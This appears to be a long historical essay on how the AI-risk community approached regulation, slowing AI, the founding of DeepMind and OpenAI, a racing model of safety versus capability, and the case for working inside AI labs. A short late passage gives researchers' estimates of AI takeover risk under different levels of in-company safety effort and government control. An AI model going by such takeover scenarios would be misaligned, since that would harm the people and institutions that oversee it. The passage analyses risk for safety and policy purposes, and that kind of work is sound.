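Other objections were that regulation would be crude, that industry would capture it, or that it would start an arms race. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) considered these thoroughly in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey that MIRI published as a technical report. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. A physics journal published a version of the survey in 2015.

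People outside the movement had already made several detailed proposals. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Another author proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate or suspend a line of research if a panel of experts found a "reasonable level of concern" about it. Yampolskiy had suggested review boards like those that vet medical experiments. By contrast, one legal scholar thought governments should fund safe AGI and otherwise not intervene.

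Sotala and Yampolskiy then went through the difficulties. A rule must define what it restricts, and nobody had found a clear line between AGI and ordinary software. One country's refusal could ruin a global agreement, and the record on nuclear disarmament and climate change was discouraging. Limits in one country might encourage others to hurry, since the first to build AGI could gain an immense military advantage. One economist they cited feared that a state losing the race might launch a nuclear strike. Interest groups would lobby to skew the law in either direction. Developers who thought the rules were silly would obey the letter and ignore the purpose, so campaigners would have to persuade the profession as well as governments. That would be hard, because a panel of the main American AI association had recently been sceptical about the entire risk.

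A survey that MIRI published in 2013 was nonetheless "generally supportive of regulation", though it left open which kind would work best. It pointed out that states had successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement, and it described an AGI arms race as one of the worst possible outcomes. But it considered regulation unlikely in the near future.

Their objection about definitions is a little weaker now, because a rule can refer to the computing power used in training, although this is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The risk of regulatory capture is as real as it was, and it exists in any industry with money.

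The fear of alerting governments looks less justified in hindsight. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and in July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Governments could see the value of AI without hearing about extinction. Warnings could still make matters worse, since a minister who learns that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that his own country should get it first.

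Sotala and Yampolskiy also reported a suggestion that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement so striking that the public and politicians could no longer ignore the subject. Its proponents worried that full AGI might follow quickly, while arms-control treaties take years to negotiate. Anyone who planned to wait for an AGI Sputnik therefore needed to have the treaty ready beforehand. ChatGPT came closest to such a moment.

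### Those who asked earlier

A few prominent people did call for regulation. In October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that there should perhaps be some national or international oversight of AI. In July 2017 he urged US state governors to regulate AI before a disaster rather than after one. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that a new agency should start by learning about the technology. A year later he told an interviewer that he had tried for years to get AI regulated and that nobody had listened.

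Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made a more specific proposal in a blog post of March 2015. He wrote that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. Companies would regularly show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how. Developers would have to adopt safeguards against accidents, and groups that complied would receive public research money. Altman thanked Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. People at the centre of the community therefore knew of the idea seven years before ChatGPT. By the end of 2015 Musk and Altman had helped to found OpenAI, and neither man's proposal had become law anywhere.

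From about 2016, the community also paid for research on AI policy. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led an AI governance programme at Bostrom's institute and published a research agenda in 2018. In January 2019, Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the US intelligence services. The centre's analysts studied, among other things, how few companies produce the equipment used to make advanced chips, which matters to anyone who wants to enforce a limit on AI. In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group founded in 2014, was arguing by 2021 that the European Union's planned AI law should cover general-purpose systems.

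The community did engage with governments through these efforts, but most of the money went to research and to training experts, and little to campaigns for binding limits on AI. Muehlhauser, who by then oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, explained in December 2020 that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the outcome. This uncertainty was an honest reason for caution, but it also meant that the field had experts in place before it had decided what they should ask for.

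### The argument over slowing down

In August 2022, Scott Alexander set out on his blog why people who feared AI had not tried to slow it. He compared the situation to a world in which environmentalists and oil companies belonged to the same community and went to the same parties. Grace (2022) summarised his reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* before disputing them. A campaign would mostly slow the United States, letting developers elsewhere get ahead. Criticism would likewise discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, leaving the reckless ones in front. Coordinating the whole world to prevent this seemed extremely difficult. A campaign would also betray AI researchers who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill kept safety on the agenda inside the labs.

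The argument that pressure to slow down mainly holds back careful companies is a good one when the pressure is moral, because a safety researcher who pleads with colleagues to stop will have most effect on those who already agree. The argument is weaker against a law, which applies to careful and careless firms in the same country alike and may burden the careless ones more. It is stronger again when competitors are in other countries, where the law doesn't apply.

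Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, published her answer on 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. On whether slowing AI was right, her first guess was a strong "probably", and she objected mainly to a double standard. People had spent a decade and a half trying to design a machine that could safely take over the world, and had found it extremely hard. When someone suggested stopping the dangerous machine instead, they dismissed the idea as too ambitious because it would require coordinating a lot of people.

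She then argued that restraint is common. From the 1970s to the 2000s, she wrote, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year. Geneticists agreed in the 1970s to suspend some of their experiments. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though no treaty requires them all to abstain, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of embryos. Useful inventions can also be delayed for years without anyone trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

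Her examples show that economic pressure doesn't always win, but none of these technologies promised profits or military power on the scale that governments and investors expect from AI, so they don't show that it would lose in this case. The vaccine example also supports the libertarians' longstanding complaint about regulation, because it shows that regulators can hold back something valuable for thirty years.

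Grace answered the argument about military and commercial advantage by arguing that a machine that would probably destroy the world if switched on would be useless to its owner, so no deep economic force would push anyone to build it. An arms race would then make much less sense, because the winner would gain nothing. She admitted that developers might misjudge the danger, or accept it for fame or money they could enjoy before the disaster. The difficulty in practice is that the companies in the race do not believe their own machine will destroy the world.

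She also thought that people who heard "slowing down AI" wrongly imagined sabotage or a utopian world government. The measures she listed were much more ordinary: persuading funders and researchers to work on something else, agreeing in advance on the conditions for stopping an experiment, limiting the supply of chips, and publishing fewer useful results. None of these would stop every dangerous project, but she thought a delay could be valuable even if it was temporary.

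Grace suspected that some of the resistance had less to do with strategy. Some people hoped that AI would abolish death and did not want to die just before it arrived. Others disliked being on the same side as Luddites, found the work too interesting to give up, or were uncomfortable about obstructing their friends. These were her impressions from her own circle. The first two reasons fit the movement's transhumanist origins well.

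### When should a libertarian want regulation?

The following year, as [open letters brought the subject to a wider public](What has the movement won from governments since 2022?), a LessWrong contributor explained why some libertarians now wanted AI regulated.

Libertarians who oppose regulation because of its results usually complain that it slows technology and growth. Someone who expects a technology to kill everyone within a decade or so may want exactly that. They don't have to believe that officials understand AI or that government tests would catch a dangerous system. They only want the state to delay AI long enough for the technical problem to be solved. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky already feared that regulators would hold up experiments on human intelligence, and the same slowness could hold up AI.

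The post also includes an example of when a libertarian should refuse. Suppose that without government action, advanced AI arrives in ten years, and that intervention delays it by another ten. The delay makes it more likely that someone solves alignment, but it also raises the chance that an authoritarian government controls the result:

| Outcome | No intervention | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI destroys humanity | 90% | 80% |
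| Aligned AI, authoritarian dystopia | 0% | 15% |
| Aligned AI, good future | 10% | 5% |

In this invented example, intervention doubles the chance of solving alignment, from 10 to 20 percent. But three-quarters of those successes end in dystopia, so the chance of a good future falls from 10 to 5 percent. Intervention would break even if only half of the successes ended in dystopia. The calculation counts only good futures, so someone who would rather live under a dictatorship than die, or who values the ten extra years, might still choose to intervene.

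One reader raised a different objection, which applies to the whole period before 2022. He argued that the value of a delay depends on how much good research it makes possible, and that early delays make very little possible. If the world had stopped making computer chips for a year in 2003, alignment research would have gained almost nothing, because there were few researchers and no advanced systems for them to study. If he is right, the community lost little by not trying to slow AI in its early years. But it could still have used those years to work out which laws it would want and to find allies in government, neither of which required a delay.

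In 2026, Yudkowsky offered another argument for libertarians who object to coercion on principle. He argued that if a product endangers only informed customers, the risk is a matter between them and the seller. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can each make their own rules, and people can choose where to live. But a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet who never bought anything and have nowhere else to go, so he concluded that only an international law can protect them.

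## Why did people who feared AI help to start DeepMind and OpenAI?

A few members of the AI-risk community saw little hope in laws, so they tried to influence who would build advanced AI. From 2010 on, they backed DeepMind, a London start-up. In 2015 others helped start OpenAI in San Francisco, largely because Google had bought DeepMind. Both companies also attracted people who didn't fear AI, or who feared Google more.

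### The founder who expected trouble

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand and one of DeepMind's three founders, worried about superintelligence before the company existed. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk on the subject to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The talk built up to the last of its 43 slides, a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s (Wood 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). Legg told TIME that he often brought up human-level AI and its risks with people to see their reactions, because many found the idea "completely bonkers".

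In 2011, when DeepMind was already operating, Legg gave an interview to LessWrong. He saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. When the interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg said the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5 percent, maybe 50 percent, and that nobody had a good estimate.

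Legg then had to explain why anyone should work on such a machine before knowing how to make it safe. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers couldn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected purely abstract work on its safety to be shaky. This position also suited him, since he wanted to build AI. A reader objected that people can study possible designs without trying to build one. That is true, but Legg's position has held up fairly well, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on large trained models that nobody could have described in 2011.

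Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, talked more about what AI could do for people. He had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience, and he wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was interested in social problems and later ran DeepMind's work on health care. So although one founder was openly worried about extinction, people who didn't share that worry could still support the company's research plan.

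### What the first investors wanted

Hassabis sought money at the Singularity Summit, the conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the August 2010 summit. His talk on neuroscience was a pretext for getting a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the event. It worked, and Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

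Thiel hardly backed DeepMind out of fear of AI. At the previous year's summit he had said his greatest worry was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. The AI-risk community brought him and Hassabis together, but Thiel invested out of a concern nearly opposite to Legg's.

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-creator, did invest out of fear. In 2007 he came across an essay by Yudkowsky, then wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings and spent most of a year reading them, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. The two met in 2009 and talked for four hours. Tallinn then gave Yudkowsky's institute $5,000, the first of many gifts. His investment fund joined DeepMind's later funding rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, and he sat on DeepMind's board.

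Tallinn explained his aim in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023): "I want to displace money that doesn't care." If a start-up is going to raise a certain sum anyway, a worried investor who supplies part of it takes the place of an indifferent one and gets the founders' attention without adding to the company's budget. The argument fails when no one else would have invested, because the worried investor has then helped to build something that would not have existed. It is more convincing for Tallinn, who came in after DeepMind had found backers, than it would have been for Thiel, who supplied 70 percent of the early money.

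Tallinn gave this account nine years after the company's sale, and he may remember the plan as tidier than it was. But his other spending supports the account. In 2012 he helped to found the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with almost $200,000, and he never pretended to be excited about AI. It is much less clear what influence his 1 percent gave him, since no decision at DeepMind can be publicly traced to him. By 2023 he thought the plan had failed, because the heads of AI companies were concerned in private but avoided doing anything public about the problem.

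### The conditions of the sale

*Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported on 26 January 2014 that Google was buying DeepMind. Hodson puts the price at $600 million and the early investors' return at 5,000 percent. DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games, but Google could offer far more money and computing power.

The founders used their strong position to ask for two unusual conditions. One, which Hassabis described in an interview a year later, was that nobody should use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. This was a practical concern. *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (Lin and Selinger, 2014) pointed out that Google had just bought seven robotics companies in a month, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the US military.

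The other was the ethics board. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted, in the year before the sale. Under the agreement, the board would control the core technology if DeepMind ever created AGI, and Google could not take it over on its own authority. A second source said that all three founders sat on the board.

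On paper this was a remarkable concession by one of the world's richest companies. But the public has never seen the contract, and both descriptions of it come from anonymous people, at least one of them close to DeepMind. The agreement covered a machine that did not exist and might never exist, which made it easy for Google to sign. Somebody would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI, and nobody outside the companies knows who.

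### What became of the ethics board

DeepMind refused for years to name the board's members or say what they discussed. At a press conference in January 2016, Hassabis told The Guardian that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was an internal body and its business was confidential. A year later the newspaper still had no other answer on the record.

Its best-known meeting took place at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, probably in August 2015. Musk had invested in DeepMind, he said, to keep an eye on it. He and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended the meeting, and by the end of the year both were backing OpenAI.

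Events in DeepMind's health division raised doubts about its promises of oversight. Suleyman had set up an outside panel to oversee an app that used hospital patients' data. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 after asking for the powers of a non-executive director. Hodson's sources say that Suleyman scoffed at the request; DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended the panel, saying its members could speak freely in public. In November 2018 Google absorbed the division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent.

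The panel had no power to block the move. DeepMind's managers negotiated with Google for a new legal structure, evidently because they wanted firmer guarantees for the rest of the company. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on these talks. The managers suggested a partial spin-off or a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in late April 2021. It had paid more than half a billion dollars for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so it saw no financial sense in giving up control. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

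The managers had little to bargain with. In 2017 DeepMind earned £54 million from other Alphabet companies and lost £282 million overall. Hassabis could count on the loyalty of researchers whom Google didn't want to lose to Facebook or Apple, and on the good publicity his lab produced. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was also sympathetic, but he gave up running Alphabet in December 2019.

The original ethics board does badly on all four tests. On cost, no one has pointed to a release the board delayed or a customer it made Google turn down. The ban on military work was more likely to lose Google business, since defence ministries were potential customers.

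Whether the deal was an improvement depends on what the founders would otherwise have done. A deal with even a secret board was probably better than a sale to Facebook on ordinary terms. If they had stayed independent, the founders would have kept the control they gave up for a promise of control later. But DeepMind would have been poorer and might have had to find another buyer within a few years.

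The board's greatest weakness was durability. Seven years after the sale, review of the lab's work had passed to a group dominated by Google, the company the original agreement was meant to restrain. It is not publicly known whether that agreement still has legal force. The military condition also weakened. Google adopted a company-wide pledge in 2018 ruling out AI for weapons, then withdrew it in February 2025.

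OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft contained a similar clause, which excluded any AGI from Microsoft's licence. Both contracts were meant to let a rich partner pay for the research without owning the final result. There is no evidence that OpenAI copied DeepMind. Such a clause is of little use unless the lab can afford to enforce it against its own funder.

### A letter that asked for research

The community's next attempt was gentler. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about superintelligence. Many researchers considered such worries science fiction and resented the suggestion that their work was dangerous. The organisers wanted their goodwill, so they published an open letter that almost anyone in the field could sign. It praised the benefits of AI and called for more research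 on making it robust and beneficial, but did not ask governments to impose any limits.

The letter was very effective at making the subject respectable. Thousands of people signed it, including the founders of DeepMind, and Musk gave the institute $10 million, most of it for research grants. But signing required no sacrifice, so a signature is weak evidence of what anyone was prepared to do.

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) calls the conference the immediate inspiration for OpenAI. It notes that Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, both signed the letter and were among OpenAI's founders months later. Landau-Taylor is hostile to the movement and wants to show that it brought its troubles on itself, but there is some support for his account from Sam Altman, who wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision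 to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had by then become one of Altman's harshest critics, and Altman may have written this partly to needle him. The 2015 emails suggest that Google was a more direct cause.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk by email that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded that it almost certainly could not. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at his firm, Y Combinator, and thought he could recruit many of the 50 best people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, while the staff would earn as much as they could at a successful start-up. The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

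Three months earlier he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in March he had proposed that governments regulate it. He didn't see the lab as a substitute for regulation, and told Musk that the project would support all of it.

Altman's argument for the lab has a gap. Even if nobody can prevent AI for ever, people may still influence when it arrives and how carefully its makers work, and a second well-funded team could bring it sooner and make its makers less careful. It also doesn't follow from the argument that someone other than Google would be safer. Altman needed a further premise, that his own group would be more careful or would share the benefits more widely.

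In June, Altman emailed Musk a plan for an AI lab. Its mission would be to create "the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", in words that Tech Emails lists among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Decoder, a small team would do the work, five people including Altman and Musk would govern it, and the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, to avoid conflicts of interest. For the other three places, Altman suggested Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who was already funding effective altruism. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

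If the SpaceX meeting took place in August, Musk listened to DeepMind's plans after agreeing to help start a competitor. Hassabis was furious. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes him as feeling double-crossed by guests he had invited in good faith (quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*). Hassabis had hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best AI developers into a single team, which people also compared to the Manhattan Project.

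Both sides thus wanted to run their own Manhattan Project, and they had revived an old disagreement in the movement. Hassabis's single team resembled Bostrom's singleton, one power with no rivals to race against. Musk dreaded this, and wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Altman's phrase about individual empowerment would have appealed to the extropians.

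### A nonprofit that promised to share

OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit research company on 11 December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion from backers including Musk, Altman, Hoffman and Thiel. It said it would put humanity's interests ahead of financial return and encourage its researchers to publish their work.

Musk had objected to the structure three weeks earlier, in an email to Altman on 20 November. He wrote that it didn't seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. He thought that paying staff a nonprofit salary plus shares in Y Combinator would confuse their incentives. OpenAI later published the email to show that Musk, who was suing it for abandoning its charitable purpose, had doubted the nonprofit form from the beginning. The wording supports that, though Musk was making a passing suggestion before the launch rather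 than demanding a for-profit company. Neither man seems to have worked out how a charity would pay for the computers it would need.

A few days after the launch, Scott Alexander raised a more serious objection to the promise of openness. He asked on his blog whether it was wise to give everyone a technology that its makers considered dangerous. OpenAI answered that if many people had AI, they could keep any one of them in check. That would not work if AI improved as suddenly as Yudkowsky expected, because publishing the method would help whoever was least careful to get there first.

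Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, privately agreed with part of this. In an email to his co-founders on 2 January 2016, he wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should share the benefits, and thought OpenAI could keep the science to itself. He added that, for the time being, sharing everything was good for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The founders already regarded openness as a policy they would later drop, although the public had understood it as a principle. Becoming less open may well have been the safer course, but the founders could have said at the launch that they planned to do so.

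### Which motives can the documents prove?

Fear of AI and the ambition to build it can both lead a person to found a lab, hire the best researchers and try to be first. Most of OpenAI's early emails became public through Musk's lawsuit or OpenAI's replies to it, so each side chose emails that helped its own case.

Legg's and Tallinn's motives are the easiest to judge. Legg talked about extinction in 2009, when it brought him more ridicule than funding, and Tallinn gave money to Yudkowsky's institute before he bought shares in any AI company. For Hassabis, scientific ambition came first, and he had planned a career in AI since he was about 20. But in 2013 he also used some of his bargaining power to negotiate for safety terms, which would have been no use to him if he had cared only about research or money.

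Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder and former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, wrote that he wanted the lab to be a "neutral group" and to change the conversation to "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Readers of *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* on LessWrong picked out this remark, among others. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but didn't want a structure that would let Musk become the dictator instead. They were refusing him control of the company by then, so they had less reason to flatter him.

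Musk's fear of AI was real, since he spoke about it publicly and funded research on it. Both he and Altman had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and one LessWrong reader noted that each had met Bostrom at least once in 2015. But Musk left DeepMind's side for a new lab because he didn't trust the people in charge. Fear of AI in general doesn't explain the move, because as an investor and a guest of DeepMind's ethics board, he had more access than almost any outsider and could have used it to argue for caution. Larry Page had told him it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Musk took this badly. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis".

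Altman's motives are the hardest to judge. He wrote about extinction before he had a lab to promote, but his 2015 emails were a pitch to Elon Musk, who was rich and whose fears he knew. The best evidence that Altman was sincere is that he proposed a nonprofit, which gave up private ownership of a technology he expected to be immensely valuable. But his June plan also put five people, including himself, in control of that technology, so he could have written it because he cared more about power than about money.

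## What is the case for working inside an AI lab, and the case against?

Few people could invest in DeepMind or help to found OpenAI, but once both companies were hiring, anyone with the right skills could try to influence them as an employee. The usual argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI, whether or not any one worried person takes part.
2. A handful of companies will make the decisions that matter most, such as how long to test a model before release.
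3. Safety researchers need the most capable models for their experiments, and those companies own them.
4. A careful company that is ahead of its rivals can spend some of its lead on safety.

The argument that someone will build advanced AI anyway is most convincing when applied to one person's decision about joining a lab. Labs hire fast and pay very well, which suggests that skilled people are scarce, so progress would probably slow if everyone who feared AI stayed away. The claim that a handful of companies make the main decisions is hard to dispute, but it supports regulating them as much as joining them.

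A more practical argument for working in a lab is access. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the effective altruism careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says labs have stronger models, more computing power, better information and good collaborators. But it adds that government institutes, nonprofits and universities now offer far more alternatives than they used to. How much a researcher gains from a lab job therefore depends on whether their experiments need a model the lab hasn't released.

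### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the idea that a leader has room to be careful. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

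A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the result is a short formula:

*leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity*

The result can't exceed 1. The formula comes from the second-place team's choice between overtaking the leader and staying behind. To overtake, it must set its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the lead, and its chance of success then equals that lower safety level. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is the leader's chance of success multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to it. The formula gives the leader's safety level at which the two options are equally good. If the leader were any more careful, the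 second team would gain by overtaking.

Suppose enmity is 0.5. If the leader is ahead by 0.1, a tenth of what a team can gain by dropping every precaution, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If it is ahead by 0.4, its safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. The rival could then win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.4, for an expected value of about 0.4. Waiting would also give it 0.4, an 80 percent chance of a result worth 0.5 to it. A lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety.

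A larger lead therefore helps, and so does less hostility. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

The effect of information surprised them. The table applies their formulas to a race between two teams with an enmity of 1. In this race, capability can vary by twice as much as a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
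|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

In the model, it is never more dangerous for teams to know nothing about anyone's capabilities than to know only their own or to know everyone's. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, and it would carry the extra risk even if it was going to win anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. If enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

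In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now know much more because they publish test scores and can try one another's products. This is a problem for a worried employee, because evidence that a model is dangerously capable may also show competitors how far behind they are.

The model is heavily simplified, as its authors acknowledged. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that information is either perfect or absent, and that teams reach equilibrium immediately instead of reacting to one another over time. A reader of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggested adding a government regulator. Another comment pointed out that some safety measures might also make an AI work better, in which case teams would adopt them even without a lead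 over their rivals.

For someone deciding whether to join a lab, a bigger gap is that the model leaves out differences in how much companies care about safety. All its teams have the same values and understand the danger perfectly, so a lead would make any of them safer. A real chief executive who thinks the danger is small may use the lead to build a bigger product instead. The formula can't predict whether a particular company would use its lead for safety, because that depends on the people in charge.

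The model also gives little support to founding a new lab. In the example above, raising the number of teams from two to five increases the chance of disaster under full information from 42 to 67 percent. The model gives more support to joining an existing lab, particularly for someone who can reduce the delay that precautions cause. It treats the delay for a given level of safety as fixed, but a researcher who finds a quick way to catch dangerous behaviour lets a company be more careful without losing as much time, and its rivals may copy the method.

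### From the conference hall to the lab

80,000 Hours did much to persuade people to act on this argument by applying for jobs. It publishes guides and a podcast, advises people individually and runs a job board. Employers can also meet effective altruists at the organisation fair at EA Global, the movement's conference series.

*Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, the first version of 80,000 Hours' guide, from June 2023, said that many roles had a high potential to reduce risk, and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance among the advantages. Less than a year later, 80,000 Hours decided to revise it. Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events since the first version had made the organisation more concerned about working for these companies.

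In the August 2024 version of its advice on working at AI labs, 80,000 Hours gave its recommendation as "it's complicated". It now described "some" roles as promising, rather than "many", and said that the hope of changing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It still recommended jobs in alignment research, information security and the design of safety policies, but warned that the large majority of other jobs at the labs, including marketing and product design, would mainly help the company build powerful AI sooner.

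It also rejected the common excuse that if you turn down a harmful job, the company will just hire someone else. A company usually offers the job to the applicant it expects to do the work best, so the next candidate would probably do less harm. But the same reasoning makes a good safety researcher more valuable, because the next candidate would probably do less good.

In July 2024, after a group of safety researchers had left OpenAI, the LessWrong contributor Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising the company's jobs on its job board (*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, 2024). Raemon thought OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless. Raemon accepted that some people might still do good there if they had a clear plan for resisting the company's culture, but did not think a job board should send newcomers into that environment.

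The person who runs the job board replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing extinction. He kept some OpenAI listings because the board was meant to help people find useful work, and listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. After the news about OpenAI that spring, the staff had restricted the company's listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that if thieves could steal a powerful model, the world would be better off with good people guarding it, even at a careless company.

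Both sides agreed that removing the listings would hardly affect OpenAI, so the dispute was mainly about the applicants. One commenter argued that anyone qualified for a safety job at OpenAI already knew the job existed. Another thought that many of the readers were very young and would take a listing as a recommendation even if it came with warnings. If both were right, the listings did little for qualified candidates and might mislead young readers. Over the following month, the staff revised the text accompanying OpenAI's listings but did not remove them.

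Earlier complaints were about more than safety jobs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes a message to 80,000 Hours' staff objecting that their job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without warning applicants about the companies' behaviour. Some of these jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support. The complaint about labelling is strong because it holds even if safety jobs at the labs are worth taking.

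### What ten people might be worth

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, made a modest case for insiders in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a company that cares little about misalignment and gives about ten worried employees a very small budget. He believed they could still reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful. Most people who worry about extinction would be outside the company, so he wanted them to prepare research that the ten could use.

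Shlegeris has also said he knows of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, that would probably remove much of the problem. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will have the time or inclination to adopt. If he is right, the labs need people who can implement known measures and managers who are willing to let them.

His colleague Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, estimated how much the risk of an AI takeover depends on the wider political situation. In his Plan D, which is roughly today's world, about ten people in each company try to get safety measures adopted. In Plan A, governments agree on a slowdown and enforce it. He first put that risk at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. By July 2026 he had raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent and left the Plan D figure unchanged.

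These numbers are one forecaster's judgement of something that has never happened, and his large revision of the lower figure shows how uncertain they are. They support political work more than lab work, since the fall from 45 to 19 percent comes from governments forcing every company to slow down. But the ten employees are already part of Plan D, and the risk might be higher without them. A slowdown would also need safety researchers to make use of the extra time.

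### A philosopher takes the job

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained why he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave.

He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that destruction. He believed no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence didn't yet justify building it, and that the only viable justification was that someone else would otherwise do so.

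Carlsmith still thought Anthropic was probably good for the world. It could do alignment research on advanced models, show the public evidence of danger and support suitable regulation. He felt worse when he imagined the industry without it. He acknowledged that this comparison left out what Anthropic's employees would otherwise have done, which might have been more useful. He was also wary of any plan that relied on the company crippling its own business for safety.

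He didn't think his decision depended entirely on the company's overall effect, because a person at a harmful organisation can still do more good than harm, depending on the work they do. But he admitted that an employee should usually expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is doing.

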